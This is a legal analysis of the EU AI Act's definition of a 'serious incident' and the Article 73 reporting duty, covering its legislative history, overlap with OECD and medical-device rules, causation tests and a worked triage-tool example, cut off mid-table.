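# The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident

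## What is a serious incident under the AI Act, and what follows from the label?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. The Act bans a few AI practices, imposes heavy duties for a longer list of uses that legislators considered risky, and sets separate rules for the makers of general-purpose models. One of the heavy duties, which also exists in medicine and aviation, is that the company behind a system must report to a public authority when the system does serious damage. The Act's term for such an event is "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines.

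In its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains what it expects reporting to achieve. Authorities should learn of harmful patterns early and be able to step in quickly, providers should answer for the safety of their products, and the public should have more reason to trust AI. The timetable has since been delayed, so although the duty to report is formally in effect for high-risk systems, in practice it will bind hardly anyone before December 2027.

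### The wording of Article 3(49)

The definition has an opening clause about cause and four lettered kinds of harm, which lawyers call limbs. The opening clause requires "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of the four harms.

| Limb | Wording | Outer limit for the report |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 days |
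| (b) | "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" | 2 days |
| (c) | "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" | 15 days |
| (d) | "serious harm to property or the environment" | 15 days |

A serious incident requires an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to at least one of the four listed harms. The Commission gives a significant drop in accuracy as an example of an incident or malfunction, but even a week-long collapse in accuracy is not a serious incident if none of the four harms follows. A near miss, meaning an event that could have caused one of these harms but did not, also falls outside the definition.

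The thresholds are uneven. Harm to health, property or the environment must be "serious", while any death qualifies. A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, which is a much higher threshold. Limb (c) has no threshold, so on its face a single breach of one person's rights would qualify. It also concerns a breach of law, whereas the other limbs describe physical or practical damage.

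Article 3 does not define "incident", "serious" or "irreversible". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) observed that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague, and that companies trying to build reporting procedures around them had criticised the confusion.

The definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) covers any AI system, not only high-risk ones. If an AI recipe app recommended a poisonous mushroom and a user died, the event would fit limb (a). Article 73 would still not require a report, because a recipe app is not a high-risk system. Other articles determine who must act on a serious incident.

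### Who reports, to whom, and how fast

Article 73, the main reporting rule, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment before sale and is covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices. Or it may serve one of the purposes listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, biometric identification, education and running critical infrastructure.

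The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. A firm that sells software for ranking job applications is a provider, and an employer that uses the software to rank applicants is a deployer.

Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the member state where the incident occurred. The provider (or in some cases the deployer) must report within 15 days of learning of the serious incident. Under Article 73(2), which activeMind.legal's *Article 73* reproduces, the report is due immediately within that period once the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". After a death, the limit is 10 days, and a suspected link is enough to trigger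 the duty to report. The limit is two days for limb (b) or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms collective interests across several member states. Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report, with the full one to follow.

Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls, one of the Annex III uses, puts a house fire low in the queue, and a resident dies. Under Article 26(5), the fire service, as the deployer, must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. In its draft guidance, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer in that time, the Commission would treat it as unreachable, and the fire service would take over the provider's duties. If the provider does answer, it has at most ten days after becoming aware of the death to report it.

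The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The Commission's examples of such changes include updating the software of the components involved, overwriting training data and modifying log files. A provider that wants to patch a dangerous fault immediately would therefore be wise to notify the authority first.

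The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures under the EU's market surveillance regulation. These can include withdrawing or recalling a product that presents a serious risk. The authority must also notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. If the report concerns limb (c), the authority must inform the national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality or data protection authorities.

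Article 73 requires less reporting where other EU law already requires reports. Providers of Annex III systems already subject to equivalent reporting duties need to notify only incidents under limb (c), and the same limit applies to medical devices. On the Commission's reading, a bank that already reports major computer failures under the EU's financial-sector rules would report under the AI Act only infringements of fundamental rights.

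Since the summer of 2026, some reports have gone instead to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to give the Office exclusive charge of two kinds of AI system. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or a company in the same group, also developed. The second is systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems of either kind report to the Office, which passes the information to the national authority where the provider or its legal representative is based. The first kind has exceptions, including systems in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

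Article 55(1)(c) uses the same term for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a class that covers the most capable models. Their providers must track and document relevant information about serious incidents and report it "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

### Fines

For the high-risk rules, commentators usually cite the maximum fine in Article 99(4). Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises it as up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of most operators' obligations. The ceiling is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms. Since the 2026 amendment, the lower amount has also applied to somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

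It is not clear whether a provider's failure to report falls under that ceiling. Article 99(4) lists the specific articles it covers, and Article 73 is not among them. A national authority could still apply the ceiling indirectly through Article 16, which is listed and obliges providers to run a quality management system. Under Article 17, that system must include procedures for reporting serious incidents. But a provider that has good procedures and fails to follow them once could argue that it has not breached Article 16. If the ceiling does not apply, the penalty depends on national law, since Article 99(1) leaves member states to set penalties for infringements of the Act generally.

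This gap does not exist for systems under the AI Office. The new Article 75c(4) allows fines at the Article 99(4) level for infringing any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". The maximum fine for a missed report could therefore be clear (€15 million or 3% of turnover) if the report was due to the AI Office, but uncertain if it was due to a national authority. The AI Office can also impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on companies that resist an investigation or ignore its decisions.

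The maximum fine is lower, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to an authority's request. It covers only such replies, so it should not apply to a provider that sends an incomplete first report on its own initiative, as Article 73(5) permits. For providers of general-purpose models, Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of turnover or €15 million.

### The standing of the September 2025 draft

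Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance on the reporting duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that deadline and published a draft, with a reporting form, on 26 September. It invited comments and asked particularly for examples of how the duty interacts with other reporting regimes (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The consultation closed on 7 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73*, 2025).

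In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a final text or a published summary of the responses. The postponement of the high-risk rules probably made the guidance much less urgent.

The draft is unfinished. The marker "[…]" replaces missing text in five places: the examples of serious environmental harm, the example for medical devices, the factors for deciding whether a provider has altered a system, the contents of the duty to cooperate, and when a deployer may treat a provider as unreachable. Paragraph 46, on when a provider should communicate with the outside bodies that certify products, stops at a colon. The section on the Commission's role is a one-line note. The Commission promises to explain overlaps with data protection,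 cybersecurity and product legislation "at a later point".

Even final guidance would not bind the courts. It can explain Article 3(49) but not amend it, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the last word on what the article means. A national court that found the Commission's reading too narrow or too wide would have to apply the Act's own wording. Final guidance would constrain the Commission itself more, because under EU case law an institution that publishes rules for its own conduct needs good reasons to depart from them. This matters more since the 2026 amendment, because the AI Office is legally the Commission, so the Commission will both write the guidance and enforce the Act for some high-risk systems. A consultation draft commits the Commission even less. It is evidence of how the Commission was inclined to read the definition in late 2025, and companies will plan around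 it because they have nothing better.

### What applies now

The 2026 amendment did not change the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). In Article 3, it changed point 14, on safety components, and added two points on company size. Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to point 49. Legislators did not rewrite Article 73 either, although Article 75(1a) now redirects some reports to the AI Office.

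The amendment removed machinery from the scope of Article 73. In the draft, the Commission had named machinery, along with lifts and toys, as a product group subject to the article. The amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I, and Article 73 does not apply to AI in Section B products. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, including ones that reflect Article 73, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

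Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The European Union postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules on classifying high-risk systems and most of the duties attached to them. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an official page with the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, shows that the article is in Chapter IX, so it was not postponed.

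The duty to report applies to providers of high-risk systems, but the rule that makes a system high-risk, Article 6, is in one of the three postponed sections. One could conclude that no high-risk system exists in law before December 2027. A possible reply is that legislators, in recital 40 of the amendment, justify the delay by reference to the obligations in those sections, which do not include the duty to report, and that a tool for ranking job applicants is the same tool before and after that date.

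Article 111(2) makes that reply hard to defend. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules apply from the whole Regulation, except the bans in Article 5, unless the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Every high-risk system on sale today reached the market before that date. The better reading is therefore that no provider of a marketed system yet owes a report under Article 73, and that the deployer's duty to inform, which is in Section 3 of Chapter III, has not started either.

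Testing may be an exception. Article 60 lets companies test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them, and Article 60(7) requires them to report serious incidents under Article 73. Article 60 is not among the postponed provisions, and the exemption in Article 111(2) does not cover a system that has never been on the market. The difficulty about Article 6 remains, so the duty to report incidents during testing is still open to argument.

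The exemption will continue after 2027. If a company first sells a recruitment tool to private employers in the spring of 2027 and never significantly changes its design, it will not have to file Article 73 reports about that tool in 2028 or 2030. Recital 39 extends the same treatment to later units of the same type and model. Only systems intended for use by public authorities have a fixed deadline, and they must comply by 2 August 2030.

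Providers of models with systemic risk got no such delay. Article 55 has applied to them since 2 August 2025, and formal enforcement of the obligations for general-purpose models began a year later, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

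## How did the definition come to cover only harm that has happened?

The rule that harm must actually occur came out of the negotiations over the Act. When the European Commission proposed the law on 21 April 2021, its definition of a serious incident (then Article 3(44)) covered any incident that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to a listed harm. The wording closely resembles the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which covers incidents that "led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. "Might have led" describes a near miss, while "might lead" describes a danger that still exists, such as a fault that engineers find in a system hospitals are still using.

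The Commission's list of harms was shorter than today's. It included death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It did not include breaches of fundamental rights, although providers had to report some of them under a separate rule.

### What each institution wanted

A regulation of this kind needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. The two took opposite positions on near misses.

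| Version | Harm that only might occur | Fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Covered | Outside the definition, in the reporting rule (Article 62) |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | Not covered | In the definition: "breach of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" |
| Parliament's amendments, June 2023 | Covered | In the definition: "a breach of fundamental rights protected under Union law" |
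| Final Act, 2024 | Not covered | In the definition: "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" |

The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) records that ministers adopted their common position on 6 December 2022. By then they had deleted both "might" phrases, so an incident counted only if it led to one of the harms. Parliament voted on 14 June 2023 and kept both phrases in its Amendment 199. Its version was also broader because it required only a "serious disruption" of critical infrastructure, while the Council required the disruption to be irreversible as well. In its recital on monitoring, Parliament also called for reports of breaches of consumer rights.

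The final text follows the Council's version in leaving out near misses, in including the word "irreversible" and, almost word for word, on fundamental rights. The negotiators also made smaller changes, replacing "damage" with "harm" and "management and operation" of infrastructure with "management or operation", so that disrupting either one is enough. Recital 155 of the Act repeats the four kinds of harm but gives no reason for leaving out events that nearly caused them. It is hard to argue that "leads to" implicitly includes near misses, because Parliament had proposed the wider wording and the final text does not contain it.

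The "reasonable likelihood" in Article 73(2) concerns only the cause. The harm itself must have happened.

The Act still refers to possible harm elsewhere. Parliament proposed a definition of a "widespread infringement" in Amendment 204, and the final version, Article 3(61), includes breaches of EU law that are only "likely to harm" people's collective interests in several member states. Article 73(3) sets a deadline for reporting such infringements, which could be read as making them reportable before anyone has been harmed. The European Commission's draft guidance is inconsistent on this. In paragraph 4, the Commission writes that Article 73 applies to "serious incidents and widespread infringements", as if either were enough, but in paragraph 32 it writes that a widespread infringement must also be a serious incident. Paragraph 32 fits the Act better, because Article 73(3) only shortens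 the deadline for a report that Article 73(1) already requires, and Article 73(1) is about serious incidents.

### How fundamental rights entered the definition

In the Commission's proposal, Article 62 required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents and, separately, any malfunctioning that "constitutes a breach of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A breach of rights was reportable without being a serious incident. The "might" phrases did not apply to such breaches, so even the Commission's text did not cover near misses involving rights, and Parliament's was the only version in the table that did.

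Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2021, moved rights into the definition of a serious incident. The change appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text dated 29 November 2021. It altered the law, though it looks like tidying. In the covering note, the presidency described its edits to Article 62 as related to its changes in the opening articles, and it did not mention the new definition in its summary of the main changes.

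The final text covers a malfunction that leads to a breach, even indirectly, whereas the 2021 proposal required the malfunction itself to be the breach. Suppose a fault in a recruitment tool deletes disabled applicants' requests for adjustments, so the employer never sees them and unlawfully fails to make the adjustments. Under the 2021 wording, the tool's provider could have argued that the employer committed the breach and the software only lost data, but that argument is much weaker under the final text.

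The move probably also explains why limb (c) has no threshold of seriousness. The phrase came from a rule that did not require the breach to be serious, and the Council put it under the heading "serious incident" without adding "serious" to the phrase itself. The Commission now tries to fill this gap by reading the limb narrowly.

The odd pairing "incident or malfunctioning" may have the same origin. The 2021 definition mentioned only incidents, while "malfunctioning" appeared in the separate rule on rights. The Council kept both words when it merged the two rules. In its draft guidance, the Commission infers from the pairing that a malfunction is not an incident, but advises readers not to treat the distinction as strict.

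### The OECD's definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries whose work includes setting standards for AI policy, published its own definitions in May 2024. It based them partly on the definition then going through the EU's legislative process, which is why they resemble it. The European Commission reproduces two of the OECD's definitions in its draft guidance and writes that reporting under the Act should align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible".

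| Element | AI Act: serious incident | OECD: AI incident | OECD: serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" | An event, circumstance or series of events in the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems | The same |
| Link to harm | "directly or indirectly leads to" | The same | The same |
| People | Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Injury or harm to the health of a person or group | Death, or serious harm to the health of a person or group |
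| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of management or operation | Disruption of management and operation | Serious and irreversible disruption of management and operation |
| Rights | Infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of law protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | "Serious violation" of human rights, or "serious breach" of the same kinds of law |
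| Other harm | Serious harm to property or the environment | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment |

The most important difference is in the row on rights, where the OECD requires a serious violation or breach before it calls an incident serious and the Act does not. If a credit-scoring system unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity, the plain wording of the Act's definition covers the event. The OECD would call it an AI incident, but a serious one only if the breach was grave enough.

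The OECD's definition is wider in other ways. It includes serious harm to communities, which the Act's definition does not. If AI-generated rumours turned two groups in a town against each other for years, but caused no injuries, property damage or breach of EU rights law, only the OECD's definition could cover it. The OECD also counts harm from the development or ordinary use of a system, and from several systems acting together, whereas the Act refers to an incident or malfunctioning of "an AI system". The OECD's definition also mentions labour and intellectual property rights, but this adds less than it seems to, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property and several rights of workers.

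The OECD and the EU both require actual harm for an event to count as an incident. But the OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and "serious AI hazard" for one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident. EU law on AI has no equivalent terms for the events that the Commission's proposal would have covered with the words "might have led" or "might lead", and Article 73 creates no duty to report them.

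### A wrong dose that a nurse catches

Suppose an AI system in a hospital recommends ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner. A nurse notices the extra zero before giving the drug, and the patient receives the right amount.

This would have been a serious incident under the Commission's proposal and under Parliament's amendments, because the error might have led to a death. It would not have been one under the Council's text, and it is not one under the Act. In the OECD's terms it is a serious AI hazard.

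If the nurse notices only after the infusion has begun, and a doctor gives an antidote in time, the event may be reportable even if the patient recovers fully. In its draft guidance, the Commission says that serious harm to health includes any medical intervention needed to prevent a life-threatening condition or the impairment of a bodily function. On that reading, the need for such treatment is enough, so some events that a hospital would call a lucky escape are reportable.

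Dosing software will often be a medical device, in which case the manufacturer may have to report the averted overdose under the older Medical Device Regulation. That regulation still covers incidents that might have led to harm, wording that was dropped from the AI Act. The exclusion matters more where no such law applies. If a fire service's dispatcher sees that an AI system has ranked a house fire too low and sends an engine anyway, Article 73 does not require anyone to tell an authority.

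### Should near misses count?

The argument for including near misses starts from the Commission's aim of early warning. Under the present definition, the warning comes only after harm has happened. It can still help prevent further harm, but the authority gets evidence later than it could have. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, which they describe as consistent with the safety science literature. They also draw on normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures in complex systems are inevitable over time. If that is right, minor failures are worth studying before a severe one happens.

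The exclusion also makes the duty to report depend on luck. The dosing system makes the same mistake whether or not the nurse is paying attention, but the mistake has to be reported only if she misses it and the patient is harmed. This conflicts with the Act's requirement that high-risk systems allow effective human oversight. Where staff are good at catching errors, a system can go wrong every week without the authority learning of it until staff miss an error and someone is harmed.

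Opponents of a wider duty worry first about the number of reports. In its draft guidance, the Commission defends a filter on reports because authorities would otherwise receive information on incidents that need no action. The Commission is discussing fundamental rights, but the argument applies at least as well to near misses. Its examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. If the definition covered any of these that "might lead to serious harm", it is difficult to think of a fault in a high-risk system that would clearly fall outside it. A tool that screens X-rays will miss some tumours that radiologists then find, and each miss could become a report. Medical device regulators already work with the same wording, so it is workable, though it would be harder to apply to a program that produces thousands of outputs a day than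 to a faulty hip implant.

Another worry is that a company that must report every near miss it finds has a reason to find fewer. Article 72 limits this somewhat by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, but companies still have a lot of freedom in how hard they look. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and found that they rarely combine learning from failures with holding companies to account. The two goals tend to need opposite designs. They give the example of a voluntary scheme run by a regulator, which fails if people who might report fear a fine. Article 73, which makes reporting mandatory, is meant to serve both goals.

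The objection about volume is much stronger against "might lead", which would cover almost any known defect, than against "might have led", which would cover only past events that nearly killed or seriously injured someone. Legislators could have kept only one of the phrases, but none of the four versions in the table does so.

Authorities can still learn of near misses by other routes. Under Article 20(2), a provider that learns its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate and inform the market surveillance authority. "Risk" here means a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A dosing system that regularly recommended tenfold overdoses would surely qualify, though a single misplaced zero might not. However, the provider makes that judgement, and the article sets no deadline in days.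 For the most capable general-purpose models, the code of practice that accompanies the Act also calls for some data on near misses.

The Act has no voluntary channel for reporting near misses. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, defines a near miss and lets companies report one voluntarily, while requiring them to report significant incidents. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes at the US Federal Aviation Administration, for pilots, dispatchers, technicians and others. A similar channel for AI would let the nurse's hospital report the averted overdose without triggering a 15-day deadline or exposing anyone to a fine for reporting late. It would address the worry about incentives better than widening Article 3(49) would, though authorities would still need staff to read the reports.

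## When has an AI system "led to" a harm?

Under the opening clause of Article 3(49), a death is a serious incident only if "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" directly or indirectly led to it. A death in a hospital that uses AI does not qualify merely because the software was running at the time.

### What counts as an incident or malfunction

The Act does not define "incident" or "malfunctioning". In its draft guidance, the European Commission compares how other EU laws use "incident" and then defines it as an unplanned or unprogrammed deviation in how a system performs. The Commission describes a malfunction as either a failure of one of the system's functions to perform as intended or a failure of the system to meet the performance its provider states in the technical documentation. The comparison with stated performance covers the system's intended purpose and "reasonably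 foreseeable misuse", the Act's term for unintended uses that may result from predictable human behaviour.

An AI system that no longer performs as intended has malfunctioned, wherever the fault began. AFME's *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a submission from a European association of banks and other financial firms, describes a recruitment tool that runs on another company's general-purpose model. An update to the model introduces a bias, and the tool starts rejecting candidates from one group. The tool has malfunctioned, even though its provider changed nothing.

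The second alternative lets the provider set its own standard. If a provider documents that its tool for screening emergency patients has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the patients who are ill, a fall to 80% is a malfunction. The same performance would not be a malfunction under this alternative in a competitor's tool that was documented at 80% from the start. Providers therefore have a legal reason to document low figures, although hospitals are unlikely to buy a tool with a poor one.

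### Can a system that works as built cause a serious incident?

Suppose the first tool achieves exactly its documented 95%, and someone among the 5% it misses dies. The tool has performed as documented, so under the Commission's definitions there seems to be neither an incident nor a malfunction. But the Commission lists "misclassifications" first among its examples, without requiring that they exceed the documented rate. One of its examples of indirect causation is a single patient wrongly classed as low risk.

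The conflict is clearer when the design itself causes the harm. In paragraph 58, the Commission describes a possible serious incident in which a system rations electricity by a proxy for household income and so cuts off poor areas. A "deviation in the characteristics of performance" is a departure in how the system works, and this system works as designed, even if its designers planned only the ranking and not the discrimination.

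The EU's Medical Device Regulation addresses this problem expressly by including undesirable side-effects and inadequate information from the manufacturer in its definition of an incident. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), non-binding guidance from a body of member-state representatives, explains that side-effects arise from normal use, not a malfunction. Manufacturers report expected side-effects as trends, provided they have already documented and quantified them. They report unexpected side-effects individually if they are serious.

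The AI Act has no such wording, but it is still better read as covering harm from systems that work as built. Otherwise, "incident" would add nothing to "malfunctioning". Limb (c) would also be much less useful if it required a fault, because software can discriminate while working exactly as designed. The drawback of this reading is that every death among the 5% could become a serious incident. The Commission could borrow a solution from the device rules and have providers report errors within the documented rate as statistics and any beyond it individually.

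### The causal test

In paragraph 13, the Commission asks whether the harm "in its concrete form" would still have happened without the incident or malfunction. If the answer is no, or probably no, the incident or malfunction counts as a cause. Lawyers call this a "but for" test. "Concrete form" presumably means the harm as it happened, at that time and in that way. If a triage error delays treatment and a terminally ill patient dies in March instead of June, the error counts as a cause of the death.

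Commentators differ on which comparison the test requires. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the test as whether "but for the AI system, the harm would not have occurred". The Commission asks instead what would have happened without the incident or malfunction, which fits Article 3(49) better. For example, a faulty triage tool may still catch more ill patients than the nurses it replaced. A comparison with having no tool may then suggest that the fault caused no deaths overall, while a comparison with the same tool working properly may show that it caused several. Article 73(2) gives DLA Piper's version some support, because it refers to a link between "the AI system" and the serious incident.

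The draft applies the "but for" test to both direct causation and secondary effects, although DLA Piper presents it as the test for direct causation and treats secondary effects as a separate category. The test can include remote consequences. If the tool wrongly marks a healthy caller as critical and the ambulance sent to them kills a cyclist on the way, the test is met, because the cyclist would be alive without the misclassification. Courts deciding on damages usually have some rule for excluding such remote consequences, but the Commission proposes none apart from its limit for user error. The lack of a rule is less troubling here than in a damages claim, since the immediate result is a report and an investigation, not compensation.

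### When a doctor stands between the output and the harm

The Commission gives four examples of indirect causation. Two are medical, and the others concern credit scoring and recruitment. In the first medical example, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, which leads a doctor to make a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision that harms the patient. In the second, a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk, and a doctor fails to detect a condition that "otherwise would have been easily identified". The doctor's decision does not break the causal chain in either case. The law firm Jones Walker picked out this treatment of indirect causation as particularly important.

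The words "otherwise would have been easily identified" matter because they compare what happened with what would have happened without the software. If the condition was so obscure that the doctor would have missed it anyway, the wrong classification made no difference. The imaging example also needs the physician to have been able to avoid the error without the analysis, though the Commission states only that the analysis led the physician to it.

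Neither example would necessarily produce an Article 73 report. Software that interprets scans for diagnosis is normally a medical device, so the manufacturer would report the injury under the device rules instead. Annex III separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so a triage tool that is not a medical device would come under Article 73 in full.

### The limit for user error

In paragraph 14, the Commission restricts causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The incident must also not be due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". Reading this second condition broadly would exclude the medical examples in the previous paragraph, because a doctor who accepts a wrong analysis of a scan has also made an error, and the provider could blame the doctor.

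The word "unexpected" prevents that. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that helps overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A provider can hardly call an error unexpected when the law requires it to guard against that error. "Wrong" use can't be enough for exclusion either, because the Commission includes foreseeable misuse, which is also wrong use.

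Other mistakes are harder to classify, such as when a doctor uploads the wrong patient's scan or carries on after a warning that the image is too blurred to analyse. The provider is the first to judge whether it expected the mistake, and it has an interest in the answer. Article 9 offers some check because it requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, and a provider that has listed a misuse in its risk file cannot later claim that it was unexpected. But this also gives providers a reason to list fewer misuses, unless authorities ask what a reasonable provider would have foreseen.

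The limit has little basis in Article 3(49), which mentions neither intended purpose nor user error. A court might still read it into the phrase "an incident … of an AI system", reasoning that a user's mistake is not an event in the system. That argument is weak where the system malfunctioned and the user's only mistake was not noticing.

The Medical Device Regulation treats user error differently. Its definition of an incident includes "use-error due to ergonomic features", and the Medical Device Coordination Group counts alarms, display scales and software menus among those features. Errors from inattention, forgetfulness or lack of knowledge are not incidents unless the design caused them. Deliberate use outside the instructions is "abnormal use", which the manufacturer documents internally.

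| Case | Does paragraph 14 exclude it? | Is it an incident under the device rules? |
|---|---|---|
| A tired nurse selects the wrong patient on a clear screen | Probably not, because such slips are common | No, because inattention caused the error |
| A confusing screen causes an error that nobody foresaw | Yes, on the wording | Yes, because the design caused the error |
| A doctor knowingly uses a tool for a condition outside its instructions, as many colleagues do | Probably not, because the provider could foresee it | Apparently not, because it is abnormal use |

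A case that paragraph 14 does not exclude must still involve an incident or malfunction of the system, and the tired nurse's slip may not. The confusing screen is the most worrying row because the Commission's wording excludes a defect that a regulator would want to hear about, especially if it surprised everyone. The Commission quotes the device definition in a footnote, including the words on ergonomic features, but does not adopt them. Asking providers what caused an error, rather than whether they expected it, would also give them something to investigate and leave less room for argument.

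The consultation was unlikely to bring much comment on the limit in paragraph 14. The European Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, has two questions on the examples of indirect causation and none on that paragraph. Respondents could raise the limit only by submitting a borderline case of their own.

### A triage tool that gets worse

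Suppose a software update cuts a triage tool's sensitivity from 95% to 80%. Take 1,000 seriously ill patients, and assume that 10% of those the tool misses die, against 4% of those it flags, because flagged patients receive treatment sooner. (The death rates are invented for the example.)

| | Sensitivity 95% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 950 | 800 |
| Ill patients missed | 50 | 200 |
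| Deaths among flagged patients | 38 | 32 |
| Deaths among missed patients | 5 | 20 |
| Total deaths | 43 | 52 |

The tool now misses 150 more patients, and nine more people die. It is much harder to say which nine.

Twenty of the missed patients died. The update caused a given death only if the old version would have flagged the patient and earlier treatment would have saved them. If the 50 patients the old version would have missed are all among the 200, the chance that it would have flagged a given patient is 150 in 200, or 75%. Earlier treatment lowers the risk of death from 10% to 4%, so it would have saved six in ten of those who died. The chance that the update caused a given death is therefore 75% times 60%, or 45%. So for each of the twenty, taken alone, the update probably did not cause the death, even though it caused nine deaths overall.

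If the provider has kept the old version and the patients' data, it can narrow this down by running the twenty cases through the old version. On average, the old version would flag fifteen and miss five. The probability rises to 60% for the patients it flags and drops to zero for those it misses. A rerun can't show whether earlier treatment would have saved a particular patient.

The result also depends on what counts as the incident. If the incident is the fall in sensitivity, the figure for each death is 45%. If it is the individual misclassification, the comparison is with a correct classification, and the figure is 60% for all twenty.

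### How likely must the link be?

Under Article 73(2), a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link is enough for most serious incidents. The Commission explains that phrase in a garbled parenthesis, which requires that the harm be "reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred" without the event. These are different standards, since a 45% chance may well be a reasonable likelihood but is not more probable than not. The difference hardly matters for deaths, because a suspicion is enough. If the twenty patients had survived with permanent kidney damage, a provider could justify reporting all twenty cases on one reading and none on the other.

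AFME found the draft's combination of "likely to be causal" and "indirect causality" confusing without quantitative criteria, and asked the Commission to clarify. Its complaint about the wording is fair, but a numerical threshold would help less than it seems, because providers will rarely know the death rates needed to apply it.

The medical device rules set a lower threshold. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, a causal relationship is reasonably possible if the manufacturer cannot reasonably exclude the device as a contributory cause, and a manufacturer in doubt must report. All twenty cases would meet this test. The AI Act's "reasonable likelihood" seems to require more than a reasonable possibility, but nothing in the phrase requires a probability above 50%, so the Commission should drop "more probable" from the final guidance.

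It could also tell providers to treat the fall in sensitivity as one incident. Limb (a) requires "the death of a person" but doesn't require anyone to identify that person. If each of the twenty deaths has a 45% chance of being due to the update, and the cases are independent, the chance that it caused none of them is below 1 in 100,000. The provider could then be almost certain that a serious incident had occurred without being able to name a victim. But the provider would first have to notice the fall, which is difficult without outcome data from hospitals because a missed patient looks healthy until the illness gets worse.

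## When is harm to a person's health serious?

Limb (a) covers death and serious harm to a person's health. The word "serious" is undefined, and it matters only when the person survives. In paragraph 15 of its draft guidance, the European Commission lists six kinds of harm that serious harm to health "can include". The words "can include" mean that unlisted harms may also count, and perhaps that a listed harm may be too slight to count.

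### The list in paragraph 15

If an AI system that ranks emergency calls puts several of them too low in the queue, each kind of harm on the list could result.

| Kind of harm in paragraph 15 | What might happen to a caller |
|---|---|
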